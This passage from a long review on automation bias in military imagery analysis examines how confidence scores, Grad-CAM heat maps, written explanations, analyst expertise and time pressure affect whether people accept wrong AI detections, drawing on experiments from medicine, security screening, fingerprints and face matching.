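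Participants' preferences were also an imperfect guide to performance in the Entin experiment. Most said they would choose the match with a confidence rating if they were short of time, although the ranked list had given the best results with the accurate aid. Knocton's participants became more trusting but no more accurate. Asking operators what they want helps an agency decide where to put information on a screen, but the agency needs a test with planted errors to find out whether the information improves decisions.

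### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments mostly involve members of the public or other non-analysts, and many concern text. They give little reason to think that newer displays have solved the problem. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on LLM-assisted decisions. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at detecting its errors. A single rating for the whole output lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, and so did marking uncertainty on the relations within an answer. The relation markings also made people less likely to open links or search the web. These people seem to have relied on the uncertainty display instead of checking, which is itself a form of automation bias.

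In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. The AI's certainty affected their confidence more than the correctness of its advice did. The differences in confidence were small, around 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and they don't show whether anyone accepted more wrong advice.

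*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that among 16 people who received AI advice without explanations, the more confident ones accepted less of it. This could reflect good judgment or algorithm aversion, since the correlation does not separate right advice from wrong. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes a case of aversion, in which people wrongly rejected an AI's confident judgments when these were accusations. An AI's high confidence may therefore be less persuasive when accepting its judgment would have serious consequences for someone else, although identifying a vehicle as a launcher is a different kind of accusation.

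Some evidence supports displaying uncertainty. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites medical research in which doctors' diagnoses were more accurate when the AI showed its confidence, and other work in which careful displays of uncertainty reduced overreliance. In the paper's own experiment, however, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews several experiments in which displays of uncertainty did not help people reject more wrong outputs without also rejecting more right ones. In one, hedged wording made people less confident and less willing to accept answers, but no more accurate. In another, people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve because they also struggled with the cases where the AI's confidence was low.

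The same thing could easily happen with imagery. If a launcher scores 0.55 because it is blurred and half hidden by trees, the analyst will have trouble identifying it for the same reasons. A low score can show that a detection needs checking, but the analyst may need another image, taken from a different angle or by a different sensor, to determine what the object is.

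## Heat maps and other explanations of a classification

A saliency map is a heat map, usually laid over the image, that shows which parts most affected the classifier's output. A confidence score indicates only how doubtful the label is. If the map shows that the label "launcher" depended on a patch of trees, an analyst has a reason to distrust the label. It is less clear whether people who see such explanations reject more wrong labels.

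### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the best-known methods. It applies to convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that shows how strongly the filter responded in each part of the image. One filter might respond to long straight edges and another to foliage. The rest of the network turns these grids into a score for each label.

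To explain the label "launcher", the software works out how much the launcher score would change if the number in each cell of a feature map rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. Its average over all the cells is the feature map's weight, which is positive if the feature counts toward "launcher" and negative if it counts against. The software then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and sets anything below zero to zero:

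weight of feature map k: αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat map: L = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

Here y is the launcher score before the software rescales the scores to add up to 1, Aₖ(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of feature map k, and Z is the number of cells. The first sum runs over the cells and the second over the feature maps.

An invented network with two feature maps of four cells each shows the arithmetic:

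| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Edges (weight 0.5)** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Foliage (weight −0.5)** | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted sum** | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| **Heat map** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The heat map highlights only the top left of the image. The foliage at the top right counted against "launcher", but it looks the same on the map as the bottom right, which gave no evidence either way. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those areas probably belong to other labels. Dropping them makes the map better at locating the object, but it also hides any evidence against the label from the analyst.

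The map is also coarse. The networks in the paper had grids of 14 by 14 cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, a common size for such networks, each cell is 16 pixels wide, or eight meters on the ground if a pixel covers half a meter. The hull of a tank would fit inside one cell, so the map could not show whether the network had relied on the turret or the shadow.

A Grad-CAM map shows roughly where the network found features that raised the score for a label. It does not show that the label is right, because a network can base its score on the correct vehicle and still mislabel it. In *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues applied several kinds of heat map to six networks that classify ten types of military vehicle in radar images. They warn that a misclassified image can have much the same map as a similar image classified correctly. They also cite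 research showing that some widely used methods produce maps that do not depend on what the network has learned. Developers can test for this by scrambling the network's parameters. If the map stays the same, it can't explain the network's decision.

### Two ways a heat map could affect an analyst

A heat map can expose a classifier's error. In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels a vehicle "launcher", but the map highlights the concrete pad beneath it, not the vehicle. Most launchers in the training images stood on similar pads. The analyst looks again at the vehicle, sees a crane, and rejects the label.

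A heat map can also make an error more persuasive. In a second invented example, the classifier labels a fuel truck "launcher" and the map covers the truck's long tank. The analyst takes this as confirmation, since a launcher would also have a long cylinder. But the map comes from the same calculation as the label, so it is not a second piece of evidence. A map for the label "fuel truck" might well highlight the same cylinder. Grad-CAM can produce a map for any label, and also showing the map for the runner-up label would make this problem visible.

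The value of a plausible map depends on how often wrong labels produce one. In the invented satellite search, 45 flags were right and 95 were false. If the map highlighted the background for 10% of the right flags and 30% of the false ones, the analyst would see about 33 background maps. Only 14% of those would belong to real launchers, so these flags deserve extra suspicion. But among the 107 flags whose maps cover the vehicle, only 38% would be right, compared with 32% of all flags. An analyst who treated a well-placed map as strong support would therefore accept many false launchers, while rejecting every flag with a background map would lose four or five real ones.

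### Written explanations of hurricane damage

The most relevant experiment with overhead images used written explanations. In *Partnering People with Deep Learning Systems*, Dougherty (2019) asked 367 online workers to rate damage to buildings in aerial photographs taken after Hurricane Michael. About half had no experience of such work, but all had a written guide. They rated each of ten images, saw a rating that Dougherty had prepared but presented as an AI's, and could then change their own. Five of the ten prepared ratings were wrong.

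One group saw only the AI's rating. The others also saw a sentence naming the features behind it, either alone or with further explanation.

| What people saw with the AI's rating | Wrong ratings they switched to |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 16.5% |
| Reasons for the rating | 31.2% |
| Reasons, and why another rating did not apply | 29.0% |
| Reasons, and a note on the AI's known weaknesses | 27.0% |
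| All three | 28.7% |

Explanations nearly doubled the rate at which people changed their minds and adopted wrong ratings. The groups that saw explanations also reported more trust in the AI. The note on weaknesses may have helped slightly, but it did not come close to undoing the harm.

People could also tick a box to say the AI was wrong. Without explanations, they ticked it for 66% of the wrong ratings and 18% of the right ones. With explanations, they ticked it for 48% and 13%. In signal detection terms, d′ fell from about 1.3 to 1.1, and the criterion for calling a rating wrong rose from about 0.25 to 0.6. These are rough calculations from group averages, but they suggest that explanations mainly made people more reluctant to tick the box and did not help them tell right ratings from wrong ones.

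They didn't accept the advice faster, though. The average time spent reviewing it rose from 19 seconds without an explanation to 24 seconds with the reasons alone. Some of that was reading time, but requiring them to spend longer on each output would not necessarily have fixed the problem. One participant's comment suggests another cause. This person usually switched to the AI's rating because it seemed to have information about walls inside the buildings, which nobody could see from overhead. An analyst could make the same mistake if an explanation mentioned a feature too small to see in the image.

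Text explanations may be more persuasive than heat maps. In a chest X-ray experiment with 85 healthcare practitioners, text explanations led to significant overreliance, and adding saliency maps to the text reduced it. Text can sound convincing even when the image doesn't support it, while a map at least directs the reader back to the image.

### Chest X-rays with boxes or comparison images

Another experiment compared two kinds of visual explanation. In 2022, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Most of the physicians were still in training. Half of the conditions used "local" explanations, which were boxes around the regions behind the AI's diagnosis. The rest used "global" explanations, which compared the X-ray with a typical example of the disease. Three radiologists had prepared the explanations to look realistic.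 Each physician received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two.

| Physicians' diagnoses that were correct | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Comparison with a typical example | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Each of the eight X-rays appeared with correct advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others, so harder images cannot explain the large gap between the columns. Boxes improved accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they made a small difference that was not statistically significant, but with only 429 such diagnoses, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

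There is no sign that boxes helped anyone catch an error, even though overall accuracy was higher with them. Three quarters of the advice was right, so the rates in the table give an overall accuracy of about 76% with boxes and 71% with comparison images. If only 32% of the AI's outputs were right, as in the satellite search, the same rates would give about 46% and 45%.

The researchers also measured "simple trust", based on how quickly physicians agreed with the advice. It was higher with boxes whether the AI was right or wrong, which they interpret as reliance without verification. That is plausible, but physicians may also have agreed faster because a box takes less time to look at than a second X-ray with a caption. Physicians' ratings of the advice's usefulness and of their own confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, so a questionnaire alone would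 not have revealed the effect on their diagnoses.

The experiment had no group without explanations, and no participant recorded a diagnosis before seeing the advice. It can therefore show that boxes and comparison images have different effects, but not whether either is better than a label alone.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Researchers disagree about whether explanations reduce overreliance or increase it. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) notes that several studies found an increase. It also describes a framework by Vasconcelos and others in which people weigh the costs and benefits of engaging with an explanation, so people who skip one may have decided that reading it isn't worth the effort.

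A simple version of the idea shows how both sides could be right. Checking a label is worthwhile if

(chance the label is wrong) × (chance a check reveals it) × (cost of an uncaught error) > cost of checking

An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes errors quicker to find, but increases it if it mostly makes the label look more plausible. Suppose an analyst thinks that 10% of labels are wrong, a check reveals half of the errors, and an uncaught error wastes 30 minutes. The analyst then expects a check to save 0.1 × 0.5 × 30 = 1.5 minutes, and will skip it if it takes two. A heat map that cuts the check to one minute makes it worthwhile. But if the map also looks so convincing that the analyst now thinks only 5% of labels are wrong, the expected saving drops to 0.75 minutes and the analyst goes back to skipping the check.

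Dougherty gives an example of an explanation that is easy to check. A classifier labeled a bird a northern flicker and listed its red beak as a reason, but the bird was holding a red fruit. Anyone can see that this reason is false without knowing anything about flickers, although the label could still be right. By contrast, an analyst who can't tell a T-72 from a T-90 gains little from a heat map that highlights the turret.

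The best evidence for explanations comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of healthy cases cleared, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. The disease detection rate was 90.4% in both groups. If that is the hit rate, the whole gain came from clearing more healthy patients, about 77% instead of 68%. This fits the argument that explanations help when they make the AI's answers easier to check, because an explanation shows where to look when the AI raises a false alarm but not when it misses a lesion. The result doesn't separate cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong, so it is only indirect evidence about overreliance.

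An explanation may also expose one kind of error and not another. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, radiologists could use one type of explanation to check individual lesions but not the reasoning that led from the lesions to the stage. The equivalent for an analyst would be a heat map that confirms there is a vehicle in the clearing but doesn't help identify it.

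Other experiments found no clear effect in either direction. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), neither written nor visual explanations significantly widened the gap between how often people followed right suggestions and how often they followed wrong ones. When 54 people tried to identify hotels from photographs, visual explanations did not affect their accuracy. A systematic review of user studies on saliency maps, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the outcomes, while features of the explanation had surprisingly little impact. An agency with a limited budget would probably gain more from improving its classifier than from refining its heat maps.

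### Tests on satellite images and similar tasks

Developers have produced many heat maps for satellite images but have seldom tested whether the maps improve an analyst's decisions. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) cites a review of about 200 remote-sensing publications, most of which judged explanations qualitatively. Only 16 used quantitative metrics. In 2026, researchers applied 16 such metrics to heat maps from a network that outlines buildings. Such metrics can show whether a map reflects what the network did, but not whether a person who sees the map will reject a wrong label.

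Sandia's work on images for nuclear safeguards comes closer. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2020) used the letter search from the team's other experiments to compare several displays, including boxes and heat maps. Correct marks raised accuracy from 74% to over 90%, while marking another letter instead of the T lowered it slightly, to 68%. Displays on the image generally helped more than text or a chart beside it. But the heat maps showed where the simulated model had found a target, not why, so they gave the same kind of information as the boxes. Gastelum and colleagues say the team later tested the quality of explanations, but none of the three main findings in their overview concerns it.

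Studies that measure trust are even less helpful. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, reports that four of seven medical imaging studies linked explanations to greater perceived trust. The added trust is useful only if it goes to correct outputs. In Selvaraju and colleagues' own, more demanding tests, untrained people who saw Grad-CAM explanations could tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both made the same predictions. This could help an agency choose between two classifiers, but an analyst has to decide whether a particular label is right.

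None of these experiments tested serving imagery analysts. An agency could test them by giving analysts the same set of right and wrong labels with no heat map, with a map for the chosen label, or with maps for the top two labels. The wrong labels should include some whose maps fall on the background and others whose maps fall on a plausible vehicle, because a test that included only maps on the background would make heat maps look much safer than they are.

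## Experience and expertise

The value of a heat map or confidence score depends on who reads it. An "experienced" analyst may be skilled at reading images, familiar with a particular machine, or knowledgeable about AI in general. These kinds of experience often occur together, but they could affect errors differently.

An analyst who is skilled at reading images can check the software's output. Someone who can tell a launcher from a fuel truck can reject a wrong label and avoid a commission error. Skill could also prevent omission errors, since an analyst who knows where launchers usually park may find one that the software left unmarked, but only if they search the unmarked area.

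Familiarity with a machine could reduce errors or add to them. After a year with a detector, an analyst may know that it often flags fuel trucks by mistake and check those flags carefully. But a long run of correct outputs gives the analyst less reason to check anything, and a detector that has been right 50 times in a row could still have an error rate as high as 6%. (As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of outputs.) Analysts also discover false flags much more often than misses, so familiarity probably does more to prevent commission errors than omission errors.

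General knowledge of AI could help an analyst recognize when to be suspicious, for example when a detector is used in a new region, but it can't help them identify the object. Among the West Point cadets and the public, this knowledge had no detectable effect on how often people followed wrong advice.

### Where radar analysts look

In *Using Eye Tracking Metrics and Visual Saliency Maps to Assess Image Utility*, Matzen, Haass and colleagues compared how people with different amounts of experience search synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images without a machine aid. They tested eight professional SAR analysts, eight people (mostly radar engineers) who worked with SAR images regularly but did not search them for a living, and eight novices.

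Each person examined 20 pairs of images while a camera tracked their eyes. One image in each pair was an ordinary SAR image. The other compared radar images of the same place over time to show what had changed. Half of the pairs contained a target, a change of the kind the analysts looked for in their daily work.

| | Analysts | Engineers and others | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74.4% | 70.0% | 56.9% |
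| Average time to answer | 9.5 s | 14.5 s | 22.4 s |
| Average time to first look at the target area | 2.1 s | 3.0 s | 5.3 s |
| Share of gaze on the target area | 57% | 42% | 27% |
| Variation in that share explained by salience (r²) | 2% | 52% | 71% |

The last row concerns visual salience, or how much a part of an image stands out from its surroundings. The researchers calculated it with a computer model of early human vision, which detects contrasts in color, brightness and orientation. For each of the ten pairs with a target, they compared the target area's share of the salience with its share of the gaze. Novices looked at the target area mainly when it stood out, while its salience made almost no difference to how much the analysts looked at it.

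Ten image pairs are too few to measure this difference precisely, and the gap between analysts and engineers could be due to chance. The share of gaze also includes time people spent studying a target after finding it, so the time to the first look is a better measure of how well they searched. On that measure, the analysts were significantly faster than the novices but not significantly faster than the engineers.

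Professional analysts can disregard a dark radar shadow because they have learned that shadows seldom matter in this task. This does not mean they would ignore a misplaced cue box, which is also very salient but marks a place where something important may be. The Israeli analysts whom Setter and colleagues tested were also SAR experts, and they made more false alarms when the software's marks were more reliable.

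The analysts' advantage was also fairly specific to radar images. When the same people searched for a T among similar letters, analysts were right 83.0% of the time and novices 83.3%, though analysts took 3.5 seconds and novices 4.7 (Matzen, Haass and colleagues, *Effects of Professional Visual Search Experience on Domain-General and Domain-Specific Visual Cognition*). Sandia's later letter searches with online workers may therefore be a reasonable guide to how accurately analysts would find Ts without help, but they don't show whether analysts would trust the boxes as much as those workers did.

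### Cooling towers

Gastelum and colleagues at Sandia later tested how a machine's errors affect experts and novices. They showed people photographs and asked whether each contained a hyperboloid cooling tower, the large curved type found at many power stations. Photographs without one showed similar objects, such as smokestacks, windmills and plumes of steam. A simulated model drew boxes around supposed cooling towers and was right on 80% of the images.

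The novices were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, and the experts were nuclear fuel cycle specialists from Sandia. The researchers say only that there were "a small number" of experts and give no exact accuracy figures, so the results show the direction of the effects but not their size.

Novices gained most from correct boxes. They did worse with a wrong output than with no model, both when the model boxed something else and when it left a tower unmarked. Experts were no less accurate with wrong outputs than without the model. They handled false boxes better than unmarked towers, so most of the model errors they failed to correct were omissions. But they were about as accurate on unmarked towers as they were without the model, which suggests that they would have missed many of those towers anyway.

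On images without a tower, the experts did better when the model correctly drew no box than when they worked unaided. The display then contained only the photograph, so they had apparently taken the missing box as a sign that there was no tower. If so, they should also have missed more towers when the model wrongly drew no box, but the experiment found no such increase. They may instead have searched unmarked images more carefully, which would help in both cases. With so few experts, though, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real increase in misses.

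The novices may have followed wrong boxes because they didn't know exactly what they were looking for. A letter T is easy to recognize once someone looks at it, but a person who is unsure whether a wide chimney counts as a cooling tower has some reason to accept the model's answer. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues report in *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models* that novices relied on the model more than experts did on the most difficult tower images. Divis, Howell and colleagues (2022) found in *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* that the model's outputs had different effects in the tower and letter tasks. They recommend testing an aid in the setting where people will use it, especially when the target is vaguely defined.

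Experts can face the same difficulty as novices. Gastelum and colleagues warn that safeguards inspectors may make decisions more as novices do when they assess unfamiliar equipment. An imagery analyst who knows Russian launchers well could be in this position when a detector labels a vehicle from another country.

### Do professionals follow a machine more?

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger comparison of professionals and novices, this time in airport security. 30 certified screeners and 31 students looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Half of each group could use an aid that was right 75% of the time. The aid sometimes raised a false alarm or marked the wrong object in a bag that contained a weapon, but it never reported "no target" when there was one.

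| | Screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) without the aid | 2.29 | 1.15 |
| Sensitivity (d′) with the aid | 2.33 | 1.49 |
| Said "target" when the aid did | 76% | 58% |
| Said "no target" when the aid did | 96% | 88% |

The aid improved the students' ability to tell dangerous bags from safe ones but did not significantly improve the screeners'. Yet the screeners agreed with the aid more often than the students did, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The researchers suggest that the screeners used the aid to confirm decisions they had already made.

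The difference in agreement may come from skill alone, because people who are better at the task will agree with a correct output more often even if they ignore it. Judging by the d′ and c of people who worked without the aid, screeners who ignored it would have agreed with about 94% of its "no target" messages and students with about 89%, very close to the observed rates. They would have agreed with roughly 65% and 42% of its alarms, respectively. The alarms therefore seem to have made both groups more willing to say "target", but there is no sign that they influenced the screeners more than the students.

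That extra readiness also led to more false alarms. With the aid, the screeners' criterion, c, fell from 0.43 to 0.17, which corresponds to a rise in their hit rate from about 76% to 84% and in their false-alarm rate from about 6% to 9%. The aid lowered their threshold for reporting a weapon but did not improve their judgment, as in the invented example of the analyst who became readier to say "launcher". Because the aid never left a weapon unreported, the experiment could not test whether professionals overlook what a machine misses. Guns and knives are also easy for screeners to recognize, and Chavaillaz and colleagues note that screeners might use an aid differently for explosives.

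### Fingerprints at the top of the list

Fingerprint examiners have long used Automated Fingerprint Identification Systems (AFIS), which are often right. An examiner enters a print from a crime scene, and the system searches a database and returns a list of similar prints, with the most similar first. The examiner then decides whether any of them matches.

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, examined how these lists affect examiners. In the experiment, 23 working examiners received 3,680 lists of 15 prints as part of their normal casework. The researchers had changed the position of the matching print. According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), which summarizes a 2012 paper by Dror and others on the experiment, examiners spent more time on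 whichever print was at the top and identified it as a match more often, whether or not it was one.

The experiment is strong evidence that experience does not make people immune to automation bias, because the examiners were professionals doing what looked like ordinary work. In normal use, when AFIS finds the correct print, it usually lists it first, so examiners have good reason to expect a match there. In the experiment, a print's position no longer reflected its similarity, but the examiners still behaved as if it did. Habit is a plausible explanation, although the experiment did not compare examiners who had used AFIS for different lengths of time.

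Paying more attention to the first print on the computer's ranked list is a sensible way to save time. But the ranking may influence the examiner's conclusion, and someone may later treat the two as independent confirmations. Intelligence reports could contain the same mistake. If software lists possible launchers in order of confidence and an analyst accepts the first partly because it is first, the analyst's agreement adds less evidence than it appears to. The analyst may also pay too little attention to a real launcher in tenth place, which could lead to an omission error. Some fingerprint examiners have proposed removing the scores and shuffling the list to prevent this kind of influence.

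Information unrelated to a machine can also sway examiners. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an earlier experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own previous judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The effect was stronger for difficult prints.

### A verdict beside two faces

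Face-matching experiments show more precisely how a machine's verdict changes a person's judgment. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) recruited 376 paid volunteers from the public, not professional examiners. The volunteers rated 12 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from −3 (absolutely certain they were different people) to +3 (absolutely certain they were the same person). Some volunteers also saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or another human.

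The labels shifted volunteers' ratings by about one step, enough to turn "somewhat certain these are different people" into "not sure" but not to overturn a confident judgment. Labels supposedly from a computer and labels supposedly from a human had similar effects, even though volunteers said they trusted computers more.

People with labels told matching pairs of faces from non-matching ones as well as people without labels did, but the label changed how much resemblance they required before saying "same". In the terms used for launchers, it changed the criterion but not d′. This is evidence against earlier researchers' suggestion that labels distract people from the faces, since distraction should have made them worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart. Making people look at the images for longer would therefore not necessarily remove the effect. Telling them to disregard the label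 may not work either. In an experiment described in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people followed on-screen labels despite instructions to ignore them.

A label should have more influence when the image provides less evidence. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found this with faces partly covered by masks. The equivalent in imagery might be a vehicle under a net, which an expert may identify no better than a novice.

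The 2025 face-recognition experiment tested numerical scores by asking 149 members of the public to compare a robber's face with three candidates, who supposedly had similarity scores of 98, 90 and 84. The researchers had assigned the scores at random. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the candidate scored 98 as most similar to the robber (4.21, compared with 3.58 and 3.20 for the others). About 74% picked one of the three as the robber, although all three were lookalikes.

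Position alone may have produced some of the difference, as it did with fingerprints, because the candidate with a score of 98 always came first, followed by those with 90 and 84. To separate the effect of position from that of the score, the researchers would have had to shuffle the scores as well as the faces.

Professional facial examiners might resist these influences better, but the task is hard for them too. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites average error rates of around 30% for professionals on simulated searches of this kind, so they have good reason to want help from a machine.

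### When an expert should defer

In theory, a person and a machine can do better together than either alone. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* explains that the person has to correct the machine's errors but defer to it when their own judgment is wrong. This is difficult because they don't know in advance which of the two is wrong. In the few experiments the paper reviews on matching pairs of faces, people fell well short of this ideal.

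A simple calculation shows how much should depend on skill. Suppose a detector is right on 80% of the images in Sandia's radar task, and its mistakes are unrelated to those people make. If a person's accuracy is p and the detector's is m, the chance that the detector is right when they disagree is:

m(1 − p) ÷ [m(1 − p) + p(1 − m)]

When the detector and a person disagree, the chance that the detector is right is 75% for the novices, who were right 56.9% of the time, and 58% for the professional analysts, who were right 74.4% of the time. Even the professionals should therefore side with this detector slightly more often than not, if they know nothing else about the image. But if they always did so, their skill would add nothing, because they would be right 80% of the time, the same as a novice who always deferred.

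Analysts can do better if they know when they are likely to be right. Suppose they feel sure about 48% of the images and are right on 90% of those, but on only 60% of the rest. Their overall accuracy is about 74%. If they trust their own judgment when sure and the detector when unsure, they will be right about 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts or the detector alone.

Analysts using this sensible strategy would still accept 57% of the detector's errors, because they would accept every error on images they are unsure about and one in ten of the others. On their own, they would have made the same mistakes on only about 26% of the images the detector got wrong. A high acceptance rate among experts is therefore not always a sign of automation bias, since they may be deferring as much as the detector's accuracy warrants.

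The strategy depends on two conditions that may not hold in practice. Analysts need to know when their own judgment is reliable, but in the Scud experiment, cue boxes made people more confident without making them more accurate. The detector also has to stay accurate on the images analysts find difficult. In mammography, the software tended to miss the same cancers as the readers. If the detector were right on only 60% of the difficult images, deferring to it would not improve the analysts' accuracy on those images.

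Long experience with a good detector could make both conditions harder to meet. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) argues from evidence in aviation, medicine and nuclear safety that even highly accurate systems lead experts to verify less, consider fewer hypotheses and miss more errors when the automation fails. Stein is arguing about safety assessment, not reporting measurements of imagery analysts, but the fingerprint results make the argument credible. An analyst who stops judging images independently will also have fewer chances to learn which ones they can judge well.

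In *AI and Expertise*, published in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, argues that decision-makers delegate their "senses and sense-making" to intelligence services because they lack the capacity to do the work firsthand. For example, a military planner cannot personally observe an enemy's missile systems.

The same reasoning applies to an analyst who delegates a search to software. Delegating makes the most sense when there are too many images for people to examine, or when the software can distinguish things that people can't. But analysts are also least able to notice mistakes in those situations. If they can't check the outputs, the agency has to rely on tests using images whose contents are known, as suggested for comparing analysts with and without a detector's marks. Those tests would also show where analysts can safely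 overrule the detector.

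## Time pressure and workload

An analyst with the skill to check a detection may not have the time. "Time pressure" can mean a short deadline for one image, a long queue of images, or several tasks at once, and each reduces checking in a different way.

### How pressure reduces checking

A deadline cuts short the inspection of a single image, mainly the search for targets the software didn't mark, because that search takes much longer than checking an object it boxed. Inspecting everything in Warden and colleagues' 48-object search would take about 19 seconds. With a limit of ten seconds, an analyst could still look at the boxed object but could inspect only about half of the others. A deadline should therefore cause more omission errors than commission errors, unless the boxed object is hard to identify.

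Doing several tasks at once takes the analyst's attention away from the image. Someone who watches drone video while answering messages may look up only when a box appears. If the software misses a launcher, nothing prompts the analyst to look, and the launcher may soon be out of the frame. The students in Skitka's study missed many unannounced events while busy with a joystick task. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) write in *Stuck on Suggestions* that most research on automation bias links it to multitasking. But the bias also occurs when people have only one task, perhaps because the machine's output is hard to verify.

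No single image in a queue has a deadline, so the analyst decides how long to spend on each. Every minute spent on one detection leaves less time for the rest, and accepting a label is often quicker than correcting it.

### The arithmetic of a queue

Suppose ten analysts share 2,400 detections over an eight-hour shift. Each detection can get two minutes of one analyst's time, or 90 seconds if breaks and reporting take a quarter of the shift.

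The analysts don't have to spend the same time on every detection. Suppose a glance takes 30 seconds and a thorough check takes four minutes. Glancing at every detection would take 1,200 of the 3,600 available minutes. In the remaining 2,400 minutes, the analysts could check about 686 of the detections thoroughly, at an extra three and a half minutes each.

The table shows what happens if the number of detections grows but the team does not. It assumes that 68% of detections are false, as in the invented wide-area search, that a thorough check catches 90% of the false ones, and that a glance catches 50%.

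| Detections per shift | Average time for each | Thorough checks | False detections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 90 s | 686 (29%) | about 630 |
| 4,800 | 45 s | 343 (7%) | about 1,540 |
| 7,200 | 30 s | 0 | about 2,440 |

When the number of detections triples, the number of false ones accepted rises almost fourfold. Detections could plausibly triple, since NGA expects its data intake to more than triple by fiscal year 2032.

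The analysts in this example trust the software no more on a busy shift than on a quiet one. They accept more false detections on a busy shift only because there are more of them and the analysts give a larger share just a glance. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call this automation bias, since they exclude errors made under an unreasonable workload. Training the analysts to be more skeptical would not give them more time to check detections.

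If the team instead thoroughly checked each detection it opened, it would finish 900 of the 2,400 and leave 1,500 unopened, including about 480 real targets. If the next shift were the same, the backlog would double.

### Experiments with deadlines

Most experiments have used deadlines rather than queues, and their results are mixed. In Kibbe and Weisgerber's ship-identification experiment, which See and colleagues describe, people had 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds to decide. The time limit had no effect on accuracy, and even the best aid saved only about 300 milliseconds compared with working alone. Each image showed a single ship, so two seconds may have been enough to take in all the information it contained. The result is therefore a poor guide to how people search a large scene under time pressure.

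Time limits did matter in a search task. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Each person had either 5 or 10 seconds per bag and could see only the part of the image inside a small window, which they moved with a mouse. On half the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated whether the bag contained a weapon.

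Accuracy was 90.4% with the longer time limit and 83.7% with the shorter one. The shorter limit raised the share of weapons missed by 9.4 percentage points and the share of false alarms by 4.0. People with less time also uncovered less of the bags that held no weapon, as one would expect if the deadline mainly cuts short the search for unmarked targets. They also searched these bags less when they had the aid. But Rieger and colleagues found no sign that people relied on the aid more when they were short of time.

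The design made such an effect hard to find. The aid was less accurate than people working alone, who were right 88.3% of the time, so participants had little reason to rely on it. It also missed only two weapons per person, too few to show whether pressure makes people overlook what a machine misses. Some of the extra misses may not have been errors of judgment, because failing to answer in time counted as "no weapon". Similarly, a target in a real queue can go unreported because nobody has finished looking at the image.

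The effect of a deadline may also depend on when the advice arrives. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect a bag, either alone or with an aid. The shorter limit reduced performance with or without the aid when the advice came before the inspection, but only for people working alone when it came afterward. Late advice may have made up for the shorter inspection.

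This is another reason to let analysts look at an image before they see the software's marks, as some of the mammography research also suggests. But analysts would then have to look at every image, which may be impossible with a long queue.

### Do people follow the machine more under pressure?

Pressure is commonly claimed to amplify automation bias, but it does not always make people defer to the machine. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the need for faster decisions could lead officers to delegate to AI even when they know it makes errors, a concern that the pace of targeting in Gaza and Iran has made more urgent. Yet they also describe the crew of the *Vincennes* as under extreme stress when it rejected a correct identification.

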